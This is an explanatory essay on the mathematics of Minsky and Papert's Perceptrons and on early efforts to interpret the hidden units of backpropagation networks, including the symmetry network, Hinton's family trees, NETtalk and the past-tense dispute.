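When a trained network fails a test, its builders can always argue that different wiring, more units or longer training would have helped. The mathematicians Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted results that would hold regardless of training. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they considered every possible setting of the weights and proved that a perceptron cannot compute some properties of a figure unless parts of the machine receive input from a large share of the picture.

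The book reports no experiments. In its last chapter, an imagined reader asks whether Minsky and Papert could simply have tested whether a perceptron recognised connected figures, and they answer "No." Yuxi Liu, who wrote a detailed modern summary of the book, recommends reading it like a textbook on Turing machines, as a theory of what an idealised device can do.

### Predicates, masks and order

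A predicate is a property that a figure either has or lacks, such as being in one piece. A figure is the set of points turned on in a grid of n points, and xᵢ is 1 if point i is on and 0 if it is off. Minsky and Papert's perceptron has a fixed layer of units, each of which takes some of the points as input, and a single output unit with trainable weights.

The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any one of its fixed units takes input from. The order of a predicate is the lowest order of any perceptron that computes it, with no limit on the number of units or the choice of weights. With all 512 association units in use, the Mark I had an order of at most 30, because each unit could have at most 15 positive and 15 negative connections.

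The simplest kind of unit is a mask, which is on when every point in a chosen set is on, regardless of the other points. Its output is the product of the x's in that set. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron of any order can be rebuilt from masks without raising the order. A unit that looks at k points can receive only 2ᵏ different patterns, so one lists the patterns that switch it on, writes each as a product, and multiplies out the brackets. For exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two points is on, this gives

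x₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

The last term is a mask of two points, so exclusive-or has an order of at most 2. To compute it with order 1, two weights and a threshold would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Points on | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| neither | no | 0 ≤ θ |
| only the first | yes | w₁ > θ |
| only the second | yes | w₂ > θ |
| both | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

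Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, which contradicts the last condition. No such weights exist, so no training procedure can find them.

Rosenblatt had already shown that a perceptron with enough association units can realise any classification of the figures on its grid, so the question of what perceptrons can compute is only interesting if their order is limited. Without a limit, each figure can have its own unit, which looks at all the points and responds only to that figure, though a grid of 400 points would need 2⁴⁰⁰ units. Minsky and Papert therefore asked which predicates have finite order, meaning an order that stays below some fixed limit however large the grid becomes. A machine can compute such a predicate for a whole figure by adding up many small observations.

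### The group invariance theorem

Some predicates keep the same value when the points of the grid are rearranged. For example, a predicate that depends only on how many points are on has the same value whichever points they are. Mathematicians call a collection of such rearrangements a group if doing one after another always gives a rearrangement in the collection, and if the collection also contains the reverse of each one.

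The group invariance theorem applies to predicates that are unaffected by every rearrangement in a finite group. If a perceptron computes such a predicate with masks, then a perceptron of no higher order can compute it while giving equal weights to any two masks that a rearrangement in the group carries onto each other.

The proof applies every rearrangement in the group to a figure X and averages the resulting weighted sums. The right answer is the same for every rearranged figure, so if the sum for X is above the threshold, all the other sums are too, and so is their average. If the sum for X is not above the threshold, none of the others is, and neither is their average. The average therefore gives the right answer for every figure. It is also a weighted sum of masks, in which each mask's weight is the average of the weights that the original machine gave to it and its rearranged copies.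 Liu shortens this to the claim that each mask equals its own average, but that is not true of a single mask, and the averaging only works on the whole sum.

The theorem can show that a task is impossible before anyone builds a machine for it. Suppose a machine must tell a 6 from a 9, made by turning the same pattern of points upside down, wherever either appears on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. The relevant rearrangements are shifts, so all the single-point masks can share one weight, and all the two-point masks with the same spacing and direction can share a weight of their own. Turning the figure upside down doesn't change the number of points or the number of pairs with any given spacing and direction, because it only swaps the two points in each pair. Every perceptron of order 2 with these shared weights therefore gives the 6 and the 9 the same sum, and by the theorem, no other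 perceptron of order 2 can tell them apart either. Minsky and Papert made the same point with two shapes of four squares each, like Tetris pieces.

### Parity

Parity is the predicate that an odd number of points is on. With two points, it is exclusive-or. No rearrangement of the points affects it, so all masks of the same size can share a weight. Let bⱼ be the shared weight of the masks with j points, and b₀ a constant. If t points are on, then t masks of one point are on, t(t − 1)/2 masks of two points, and so forth. The sum depends only on t:

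f(t) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t(t − 1)/2 + b₃t(t − 1)(t − 2)/6 + …

If no mask has more than k points, this is a polynomial of degree k at most.

For the machine to be right, f must be above the threshold at every odd t from 0 to n and not above it at every even t. A horizontal line just above the threshold can therefore pass below all the values at odd t and above all the values at even t. The curve must cross this line between each pair of consecutive integers from 0 to n, which makes n crossings. A polynomial of degree k can cross a horizontal line at most k times, so k is at least n. An order of n is also enough, because a unit that looks at every point can compute anything, so the order of parity is exactly n.

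For three points, the weights 1, −2 and 4 work with any threshold from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

| Points on | One-point masks on | Two-point masks on | Three-point masks on | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 |

Parity has order 400 on the 400 sensors of the Mark I. With at most 30 connections per unit, no wiring or training could have made the machine tell odd numbers of lit sensors from even ones. A unit that isn't connected to every sensor responds to as many odd figures as even ones, because switching a sensor it misses changes the parity without changing the unit's response. Rosenblatt called such a unit a dud, and for this task every association unit in the machine would have been one.

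Parity is the extreme case of a property that can be detected only by looking at all the inputs together. Nobody needed a perceptron to recognise it, and Minsky and Papert went on to study properties that matter more to vision.

### Connected figures

A figure is connected if one can travel between any two of its points through neighbouring points that are on. Minsky and Papert proved that this predicate doesn't have finite order, by way of a simpler problem. Take m boxes with 4m² points in each, and ask whether every box has at least one point on. Points in the same box are interchangeable, so averaging turns the sum of a perceptron of order k into a polynomial in the numbers of points on in each box, t₁ to tₘ, with a degree of at most k. Now let all these numbers depend on one number s:

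t₁ = (s − 1)², t₂ = (s − 3)², …, tₘ = (s − 2m + 1)².

As s goes from 0 to 2m in whole steps, one box is empty when s is odd and no box is empty when s is even. The right answer therefore changes 2m times, which requires a polynomial of degree at least 2m. Substituting the squares at most doubled the degree, to 2k, so k must be at least m.

The same boxes can be drawn as rows of a grid 4m² points wide and 2m + 1 rows high. Every point in the odd-numbered rows is switched on, and the m rows in between are the boxes. The figure is connected only if each of these m rows has at least one point on to bridge the gap, so a perceptron that recognised connected figures would also solve the problem of the boxes. With m = 10, the grid has 400 × 21 = 8,400 points, and the order must be at least 10. The minimum order grows without limit as the grid gets larger. For square grids, the book gives a stronger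 result, that the order grows at least in proportion to the length of the side.

A machine that works through a picture step by step can easily determine whether a figure is connected. Minsky and Papert described a small program that moves over the figure and stores at most two locations at a time. On a grid of 400 points, that takes 18 bits of memory, apart from a fixed set of internal states. They took the contrast with the perceptron to mean that testing connectedness requires a series of steps, which a perceptron cannot carry out because it makes all its observations at once.

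### The Euler number

One property of a figure's overall shape does have finite order. The Euler number is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. One can find it without identifying a single piece or hole:

Euler number = points on − pairs of neighbours on + 2 by 2 squares on.

The largest mask in this sum has four points, so a perceptron of order 4 can compare the Euler number with a threshold.

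| Figure | Points | Pairs | Squares | Euler number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid 3 by 3 block | 9 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| the block without its centre | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| the block without its centre, and a separate point | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The computer scientist Michael Paterson proved that the Euler number is essentially the only such property, and Minsky and Papert included his theorem in the book. If a predicate of finite order depends only on how the parts of a figure connect, and not on its size, position or outline, its answer depends on the Euler number alone. This gives a second argument about connectedness. In the table, the solid block is in one piece and the last figure is in two, but both have an Euler number of 1, so no predicate of this kind can distinguish them.

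Combining simple predicates can also easily produce one that does not have finite order. On a grid divided into three equal parts, A, B and C, the predicate "more points are on in A than in C" has order 1, since the weights can be +1 in A and −1 in C. "More points are on in B than in C" has order 1 for the same reason. The predicate that is true only when both of these are true does not have finite order.

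The same happens with figures in context. "The figure is a horizontal line across the grid" has order 2, but "the figure contains a horizontal line across the grid" has no finite order. Murray had seen a similar effect in the Mark I, which did worse at finding its cross when he laid another pattern over it. The CIA's advisers had expected other programs to isolate each object and pass it to a perceptron. The theorem doesn't explain Murray's scores, which came from one small grid, but it shows that the difficulty would have returned on larger grids, whatever the training.

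### Weights larger than the table

Computing parity with masks also takes enormous weights. Suppose the sum must be at least 1 for an odd figure and at most 0 for an even one. Then f rises by at least 1 from t = 0 to t = 1, falls by at least 1 from t = 1 to t = 2, and so on. The weight b₂ is the second change minus the first, so it is −2 or lower. The weight b₃ is the third change, minus twice the second, plus the first, so it is at least 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The signs keep alternating and the minimum size doubles with each weight, so bⱼ is at least 2ʲ⁻¹ in size. The last weight must be at least 524,288 in size for 20 points, and for 400 points the minimum has 121 digits.

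These weights would also take very long to learn. The convergence theorem guarantees that error correction will finish, but Liu uses the size of the weights to show that a machine starting from zero needs at least 2ⁿ/n corrections to learn parity on n points. For 20 points, that is more than 52,000 corrections.

Other predicates need even larger weights. A perceptron of order 4 can tell whether a figure on a line is symmetric. Minsky and Papert's construction compares the left and right halves within every pair of end points, and gives wide pairs so much more weight than narrow ones that the outermost pair outweighs the rest. By Liu's estimate, the weights grow roughly as the square of d!, where d is the width of the figure and d! is the product of the whole numbers up to d. For a width of 20, that square has 37 digits. In 1986, a network trained by backpropagation learned to recognise symmetry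 differently, with only two hidden units.

A person who has grasped a rule can state it more briefly than its cases. But when a perceptron's weights grow faster than exponentially, storing them may take more memory than storing a complete list of the figures it accepts. Minsky and Papert wrote that this "strains the idea that the machine is making some kind of abstraction".

This is a good test of whether a network has learned a rule, but their evidence for the network's failure is narrow. The fastest growth in that chapter comes from two contrived examples in which they restricted the shapes of the masks, and Liu points out that they never used these results elsewhere in the book. For parity, the size of the weights depends on the choice of masks. One can also compute parity with n units that each look at all the points, where the first switches on when at least 1 point is on, the second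 when at least 2 are on, and so on up to n. Alternating weights of +1 and −1 are then enough, although the order is still n, as the theorem requires.

Even with masks, the length of the rule depends on what the person describing it knows. A machine for 20 points with a separate weight for every mask stores 1,048,575 weights, while a table of answers needs only 1,048,576 bits. Someone who knows that masks of the same size share a weight can describe the same machine with 20 numbers, or with a single line saying that the weight is 1 for a single point and is multiplied by −2 for each additional point.

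### A standard form for weights

The group invariance theorem was a tool for proofs, but it also provides a way to simplify some networks before interpreting their weights, which the Mark I's operators lacked. If a network computes a symmetric function, replacing its weights with averages produces a simpler network that gives the same answers.

The AND unit with weights of 0.7 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.9 is a small example. AND stays the same when its two inputs are swapped, so both weights can be replaced by their average, 0.55. One active input then gives 0.55, below the threshold, and two give 1.1, above it. The difference between the original weights was therefore an accident of training and was not needed to compute AND.

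The method requires knowing beforehand that the function is symmetric, which is often what someone inspecting a network wants to find out. If the function is only nearly symmetric, averaging can produce a network that computes something else. The averaged network can be used to explain the original machine's answers but not how it arrived at them, because averaging removes whatever was particular to the original weights.

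The Mark I would have posed a further problem because its association units took input from random sets of points, and the machine lacked most of the shifted copies of those sets. Averaging over all 400 shifts of the grid would require an imagined machine with up to 400 × 512 = 204,800 association units instead of the actual 512, though still with only 512 different weights. The theorem also needs a finite group. Minsky and Papert claimed an extension to infinite grids with bounded weights, but Liu gives a counterexample that breaks their proof, and he has not found a replacement.

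### Networks with more layers

All these results apply to networks with a fixed layer of units and one layer of adjustable weights. A network with another layer can easily compute exclusive-or. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and the output unit switches on when OR is on and AND is off. Liu worked this out in a few minutes when he first heard that neural networks could not compute exclusive-or.

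Minsky and Papert knew this, and noted that one could build a universal computer entirely out of such units. They objected that an unrestricted network can compute anything, so there is nothing left to prove about it. They called this "the monster of vacuous generality". But if every unit in every layer can take only a limited number of inputs, the network is again confined to predicates of finite order. For example, with two fixed layers of units that take ten inputs each, no unit can depend on more than 100 points.

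Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to networks with many layers. They called this their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and in the same sentence said that explaining or rejecting it was an important research problem. The judgment was a poor guess, and none of their proofs depends on it, though later writers often quote it as if it were one of the theorems.

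### What stopped the early networks

According to the usual story, *Perceptrons* proved that a perceptron could not compute exclusive-or, and researchers then gave up on neural networks until the 1980s. Minsky joked in 1994 that people often cited the book and never read it. In *One AI or Many?*, republished by Daily Papert, Papert retold the story as a fairy tale in which cybernetics has two daughters, a natural one who models the brain and an artificial one who writes programs. The artificial daughter wants the research money of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for herself, and her followers use the book as a weapon against her sister. Papert was mocking the tale, though he admitted that there had been some hostility behind the research.

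Perceptron research was already in decline when Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. By 1963 the Navy could no longer pay for the work, in January 1966 the CIA's photographic centre left it out of a new contract, and in 1967 the Mark I was on its way to the Smithsonian. In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran finds that researchers had almost abandoned neural networks in the second half of the 1960s, as symbolic AI emerged. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and symbols whose meaning people have defined.

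According to Olazaran, the leading groups left neural network research for different reasons. Widrow's group moved to adaptive filters for signals, where a single layer of weights was very useful. The Stanford Research Institute team turned to a mobile robot controlled mainly by symbolic programs. Rosenblatt began testing whether extracts from the brains of trained rats could pass on what the rats had learned. None of these groups had found a good way to train several layers at once. Widrow's MADALINE avoided the problem by keeping the last layer fixed.

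This rules out the book's publication as the cause of the research ending, but not its arguments, because Minsky had been criticising perceptrons in public for years, and he and Papert circulated drafts of their results before 1969. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, asks how people came to read the proofs as a reason to abandon neural networks altogether. He distinguishes how researchers in the area interpreted the results from the official history told afterwards, a distinction that Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) also draws on. The proofs left researchers ample scope to disagree about what they meant. He argues that the official reading prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an institution with its own funding and authority, and this reading helped to justify it.

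Minsky and Papert gave another account in the 1988 edition, which added a prologue and an epilogue to the corrected 1972 text. They argued that progress had already nearly stopped because the field lacked an adequate theory, and that researchers needed the interruption to develop ideas about representing knowledge. They had an obvious interest in this version, but Olazaran, who had no such interest, agrees with them on the timing.

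Liu puts more weight on the technology. His summary of *The Perceptron Controversy*, his essay on the affair, says that neural networks died out in the 1960s because technical limits kept them from scaling, and recovered once backpropagation removed those limits. In the discussion below the summary, a computer engineer argues that early hardware favoured small serial programs because a network has to use every weight for every answer. A reply estimates that training TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon network of the 1990s, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations. A machine with 10,000 magnetic-core weights, each updated 10,000 times a second, could have done that many in under three days. The estimate leaves out the circuits needed to calculate each update, and it assumes backpropagation, which engineers in the 1960s did not have. If it is even roughly right, the lack of a training method held them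 back more than the price of hardware did.

*Perceptrons* therefore probably played a smaller role than it does in the story. Most of the people it might have discouraged had already left the field, but for more than a decade it gave others a respectable reason not to start working on neural networks.

### Opacity and the turn to symbolic programs

Bau writes that Minsky steered funding in the 1970s away from machine learning and towards symbolic AI because he wanted human intention, logic and interpretability to be central. He also thinks ignorance of what happens inside learning machines was one reason computer scientists were slow to adopt them.

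Bau cites no source for Minsky's motive, but he retells a well-known parable about Gerald Sussman, then a novice programmer at MIT, who was training a network to play tic-tac-toe. Sussman told Minsky that he had wired it at random so that it would have no preconceptions about the game. Minsky shut his eyes, and when Sussman asked why, he answered, "So that the room will be empty." The point is that a randomly wired network does have preconceptions, and its builder doesn't know what they are. This is a kind of complaint about opacity, but it concerns wiring that Sussman had chosen not to look at, and a parable is weak evidence of what influenced research funding.

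The funding part of Bau's claim has better support, though his date is too late. Symbolic AI did come to control the resources, according to Olazaran, but neural networks had lost most of theirs before 1970.

*Perceptrons* partly supports Bau. Minsky and Papert cared whether a machine could be understood, and in their remark about abstraction they treated a mass of unwieldy weights as a sign that the machine had not grasped anything. But they mostly wanted to understand the task and the class of machines, and they objected to networks with many layers because they could prove nothing about them. Their argument does not depend on an operator being unable to read the weights of a particular trained network.

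As an example of a better approach to vision, Minsky and Papert described a program for analysing scenes made of simple blocks. It finds edges, joins them into outlines, fills in the faces, and then groups the faces into solid bodies, with special rules for blocks that partly hide one another. A programmer can stop it after any step and compare the result with the picture. This makes the program easy to inspect, but they recommended it because it divided the problem of seeing into steps.

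## Reading hidden units by hand, 1986 to 1991

Minsky and Papert had doubted that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to networks with several trainable layers, but in the mid-1980s a practical method for training such networks spread quickly. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams called it backpropagation in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), and noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found versions of it independently. The method can stop at settings that are not the best ones, so it has no guarantee like the perceptron's convergence theorem, but it solved problems that no single layer of weights can solve.

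The Mark I's association units had fixed wiring, which the laboratory could look up on its printed lists. But backpropagation changes the connections into the middle layers too, so nobody knows beforehand what the units there will respond to. Rumelhart and his colleagues reserved the name "hidden unit" for units of this kind.

### Backpropagation

A unit's total input x now includes a constant called the bias, which works like a threshold with the opposite sign. The unit's output is

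y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 when x is zero. For each example, training has a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass computes the outputs layer by layer. If d is the right value for an output unit, the error is half the sum of (y − d)² over the output units.

The backward pass works out how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly:

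1. For each output unit, compute δ = (y − d) × y(1 − y). This is the slope of the error with respect to the unit's total input.
2. For each connection into the unit, multiply δ by the signal that the connection carries. This gives the slope for that weight.
3. For a hidden unit with output h, multiply the δ of every unit it feeds by the weight of the connection, add up the results, and multiply by h(1 − h). This is the hidden unit's own δ, and step 2 then gives the slopes for its incoming weights.
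4. Continue down to the input, then move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a hidden unit with an output of 0.5 feeds an output unit through a weight of 4, with no bias. The total is 2, the output is 0.88, and the right answer is 0. The output unit's δ is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.09, so the slope for the weight of 4 is half that, about 0.05. The hidden unit's δ is 0.09 × 4 × 0.25, also about 0.09. If one of the hidden unit's inputs is 1, the slope for that input's weight is also about 0.09. Both slopes are positive, so both weights should go down.

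The factor y(1 − y) shows why the perceptron's hard switch had to be replaced. A hard switch has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, so no correction could pass back through it. The starting weights also have to be random, because two hidden units that start with equal weights receive equal corrections and stay identical.

The training examples give the right values only for the output units. Rumelhart and his colleagues pointed out that the procedure therefore has to determine when each hidden unit should be active, which amounts to deciding what the unit represents. Their paper's title claims that the procedure learns representations, but correct answers alone cannot support that claim. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) likewise was not surprised that his network could learn its examples, and wanted to know whether its internal codes were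 sensible.

Bau treats this work as an early case of interpreting a network after training, done by people looking for a plausible model of the brain. They wrote, however, that the learning procedure in its current form was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

### The symmetry network

One of their tests was to tell whether a row of six inputs, each on or off, reads the same in both directions. A network without hidden units cannot do it, because a single input gives no evidence either way. Rumelhart and his colleagues gave their network two hidden units and let it go through all 64 possible inputs 1,425 times. It ended with these weights:

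| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Second hidden unit | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

In each row, inputs at the same distance from the middle have weights of equal size and opposite sign. A symmetric pattern switches on both inputs of a pair or neither, so every pair cancels and the sum is zero. Both hidden units have a negative bias and therefore stay off. The output unit has a positive bias of 6.4, so it comes on and signals symmetry.

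The sizes of the weights, 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, are nearly in the ratio 1:2:4, which keeps other patterns from cancelling. Each pair can add its weight to the sum, subtract it, or add nothing. If the outermost pair doesn't match, it contributes 14.2, and the other two pairs together can offset at most 10.8. If the outermost pair matches but the innermost doesn't, the innermost contributes 7.2, and the middle pair can offset at most 3.6. If only the middle pair doesn't match, nothing offsets its 3.6. The sum is therefore zero only when all three pairs match.

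| Input | Sum for first unit | Sum for second unit | Hidden unit on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 14.2 | −14.2 | first |
| 0 1 0 0 0 0 | −3.6 | 3.6 | second |
| 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 3.4 | −3.5 | first |

The network needs the second unit because an imbalance can be negative, and a negative sum keeps the first unit off. Whichever unit turns on sends −8.8 to the output unit, lowering its total to −2.4 and turning it off. If every weight had been 5 or −5, with the signs unchanged, the pattern 1 1 0 0 0 0 would have given 5 − 5 = 0, and the network would have classified it as symmetric.

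This is the most complete reading of a trained network from the period. It accounts for all 64 inputs, and anyone can check it by hand. The researchers had not thought of the solution themselves. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer account of the method, reports their surprise that two hidden units were always enough. The network in that account came from a separate run of 1,208 presentations of each pattern and had the same 1:2:4 ratio. A recent re-implementation, *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, also reports this ratio.

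The longer account also wrongly says that for an asymmetric pattern a hidden unit will come on and turn on the output unit. The output unit is already on when both hidden units are off, so it would then be on for every pattern. A reader can resolve the error by checking the weights, but only because someone had worked out how this network uses them.

The reading also reveals a weakness in the solution. If each further pair of inputs doubles the largest weight, a row of 20 inputs needs weights in a ratio of 1 to 512, and a row of 400 needs a largest weight 2¹⁹⁹ times the smallest, a number with 60 digits. These weights are far smaller than those of Minsky and Papert's perceptron for the same task, but they still grow in the way that made Minsky and Papert doubt whether a machine had abstracted anything. A person might prefer a network with two hidden units for each pair of inputs. It would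 need more units for longer rows, but its weights would stay small and the function of each unit would be obvious.

### Units with more than one reading

In the small networks of the longer account, hidden units could compute different functions for the same task. Rumelhart and his colleagues first showed a hand-designed network for exclusive-or whose single hidden unit computes AND. They then trained a network with the same layout, and its hidden unit came on when neither input was on, while direct connections from the inputs handled the case where both were on.

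Trained on parity with four inputs, the network learned to solve the problem by counting, with one hidden unit per input, but it counted the inputs that were off instead of those that were on. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of the counting solution before they ran the program.

Another of their networks shows that "on" and "off" may not be enough to describe a unit. They made all the information from two inputs pass through a single hidden unit on its way to four outputs, one for each input pattern. After 5,226 presentations, the unit had a different activation for each pattern: fully on for the first input alone, fully off for the second alone, about 0.2 for both and about 0.6 for neither. An observer who recorded only whether the activation was above 0.5 would have correctly concluded that the unit detected the absence of the second input, but would have missed half of the information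 it passed on.

### Hinton's family trees

Hinton wanted to know whether a network could find useful properties of people that nobody had given it. He drew two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Together the trees held 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer", using 12 relationships such as father, wife and niece. The network received the first person and the relationship, and had to switch on the output units for everyone who completed the fact.

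Each person had a separate input unit, so every pair of people was equally similar in the input. The 24 input units for people fed only six hidden units, and the 12 for relationships fed another six. Signals then went through a layer of 12 units and a layer of six to the 24 outputs. Since 24 people had to share six units, each person's code was a pattern of activation across those six.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and printed a diagram of the weights into the six units that represented people. White rectangles stood for positive weights and black ones for negative, and larger rectangles stood for weights of greater magnitude. For each unit, the top row showed the weights from the English people, and the weight from each person's Italian counterpart was directly below.

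The weights for unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had nearly the same code. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. None of the six units encoded a person's sex. Hinton thought this was probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer. One of the six units for relationships only predicted that sex.

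Hinton trained the network so that the diagram of its weights would be easier to read. After each change he reduced every weight by 0.2 per cent, so idle weights faded and a weight stayed large only if error correction kept restoring it. Without this decay the network learned the facts in 573 sweeps, but he trained the version for the diagram for 1,500. Hinton noted that the decay can also divide one job between two units. This happens because the decay favours a smaller sum of squared weights, and two weights of 2 have squares that add up to 8, while a single weight of 4 has a square of 16.

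The four facts that Hinton held back from training give some support to his reading. The network got all four right in one run and three in another with different starting weights. The better-known paper in *Nature* reports only the first run. In every test case he illustrated, the network also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family, a mistake one would expect if the two families share a code for everything except nationality.

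The diagram leaves much unexplained. Hinton interpreted three of the six units that encode people and said nothing specific about units 3, 4 and 5. The weights into a unit show which people activate it, but its effect depends on the later layers, and he did not trace how the 12 central units combined a generation with a relationship to reach an answer. He had also drawn the family trees himself and knew which properties to look for.

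Hinton suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active, rather than saying that the unit's activity means a person is old. This avoids the common overstatement of treating "old", which is the reader's name for the list, as a fact about the network.

### NETtalk and cluster analysis

Terrence Sejnowski, of Johns Hopkins University, and Charles Rosenberg, of Princeton, trained a network too large for anyone to read in this way. Their 1987 paper, *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, described NETtalk, which turned written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. It took seven letters at a time as input and gave the phoneme for the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, for the letters and some punctuation. The resulting 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs. Counting a threshold for every unit, training adjusted 18,629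 numbers.

A version with 120 hidden units, trained on the 1,000 most common English words, got 98 per cent of the phonemes right. On a dictionary of 20,012 words it scored 77 per cent without further training and 90 per cent after five training passes through the dictionary. A network with no hidden units reached 82 per cent on the common words, so a network can learn much of English pronunciation without them.

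Sejnowski and Rosenberg had a good argument that the network had not simply stored its words. When they changed the weights by random amounts of up to 0.5 in either direction, performance hardly changed, so about four bits are enough for each weight. At that precision, the standard network takes up about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary takes up nearly two million. However, the network gets some of the words wrong, so it can't completely replace the dictionary.

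Sejnowski and Rosenberg first examined the hidden units by drawing their activations for one word after another. About 20 per cent of the units were highly active for any given input. A few had a clear role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most helped represent several regularities at once. Researchers later found the same difficulty in language models and called it superposition.

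They therefore stopped looking for the meaning of single units and compared whole patterns. Their method had three steps:

1. List the pairs of a letter and a sound in the training words, such as the letter c sounding like k. There were 79.
2. For each pair, average the activation of every hidden unit over all the times the pair occurs. This gives a list of 80 numbers.
3. Join the two most similar lists into a group, then the next most similar lists or groups, until everything is in one tree. The distance between two groups is the distance between their two least similar members.

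With two hidden units and four pairs, the averages might be (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) for two vowels, and (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) for two consonants. The vowels join first because they are only 0.14 apart, followed by the consonants, which are 0.22 apart. The two groups join last, at a distance of 1.06, so the tree's main division is between vowels and consonants.

The main division in NETtalk's tree was a complete separation of vowels from consonants. Vowel letter-sound pairs tended to group by letter, while consonant pairs grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. They found that the final weights were completely different and could not match units with the same function across the networks, but the trees agreed except in some details.

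Two networks can look unrelated weight by weight and still organise their inputs in the same way, so for anyone inspecting a network, describing that organisation is more useful than describing the weights. However, the organisation reveals less about how the network works. The tree shows that the patterns for vowels and consonants differ, but not that the output units use the difference, and averaging hides how a unit responds in any particular word.

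Some of the structure may also come from the task. The output code described each sound by features such as the height of a vowel or the voicing of a consonant, so the network had to produce different outputs for vowels and consonants. Even before training, pairs with the same letter would have had similar averages, since the same central input was on for all of them. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not report a tree for an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the structure came from training.

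A follow-up, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, dealt with part of this problem by analysing a network whose code for sounds contained no such features. The hidden units still seemed to arrange the vowels by height and by where in the mouth a speaker makes them, and the network tended to confuse vowels that were close in this arrangement. But further study showed that much of the arrangement was already present in the direct correspondence between the vowels and their spellings. The analysis had revealed a pattern in English that the network had learned, which is weaker evidence that the hidden units had formed a model of the mouth.

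### Removing units

A picture of the weights or a tree of average activations describes what is in the network. To find out whether the network depends on it, researchers have to alter the network and see what changes. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded from their damage tests that no single unit was essential, but those tests changed all the weights slightly and did not remove any unit.

Removing a unit to see what changes is called ablation. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky turned it into a measurement in *Using relevance to reduce network size automatically* (1989). They defined a unit's relevance as

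relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit.

Removing each unit in turn to measure its effect on the error takes a long time in a large network, so Mozer and Smolensky estimated the effect instead. They imagined a gate that multiplies a unit's output by a number, normally 1, or 0 when the unit is removed. Backpropagation can compute how fast the error changes as the gate begins to close, and they used this rate to estimate the unit's relevance. They then removed the least relevant units and trained the network further if necessary.

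Mozer and Smolensky mainly wanted smaller networks, but their relevance measure also gives some information about what units do. In one of their tests, the right answer was "yes" whenever two particular inputs were both on, with one exception: it was also "yes" when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit came to handle the rule and another the exception, and the unit for the rule had the higher relevance.

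Of the symmetry network's 64 input patterns, 8 are symmetric. Reversing an asymmetric pattern changes the sign of both hidden units' sums, so 28 of the other 56 patterns switch on the first hidden unit and 28 switch on the second. Without either unit, the network would call that unit's 28 patterns symmetric. An error count would therefore show that the two units are equally relevant, but discovering that they respond to opposite imbalances would require looking at which patterns the network got wrong.

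Relevance can also be close to zero for a unit whose computation the network needs. Suppose two identical hidden units each send −3 to an output unit with a bias of 2. Either is enough to keep the output off, so removing one changes very little, but removing both turns the output on. Hinton's weight decay makes such pairs more likely because it can split a computation between two units. A low relevance therefore justifies removing that unit from that network, but it doesn't prove that the network makes no use of what the unit computes.

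### The past-tense dispute

The most heated argument of these years about what a network had learned concerned one with no hidden units. In 1986 Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that learned to turn the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. They trained it first on a few common verbs, mostly irregular, and then added several hundred more. For a time it then put the regular ending on irregular verbs it had earlier got right, much as children say "goed". Rumelhart and McClelland took this as evidence that a network can behave as if it were following a rule even though no one has written a rule into it.

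Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged in their account of backpropagation that this network's designers had assumed an internal code that seemed reasonable, rather than having the network learn one. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince examined that code and the training in detail, whereas most readers had looked at the scores.

They showed first that the code limited what any amount of training could achieve. The code recorded only the sound of a verb, in fragments of three neighbouring sounds. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so the network had to give them the same past tense, although English has "rang" for one and "wrung" for the other. The code also made reversing the sounds of a word, which no language does to form a tense, as easy to learn as copying the word and adding an ending. Some of the network's answers for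 new verbs, such as "membled" for "mail", were unlike anything a child says.

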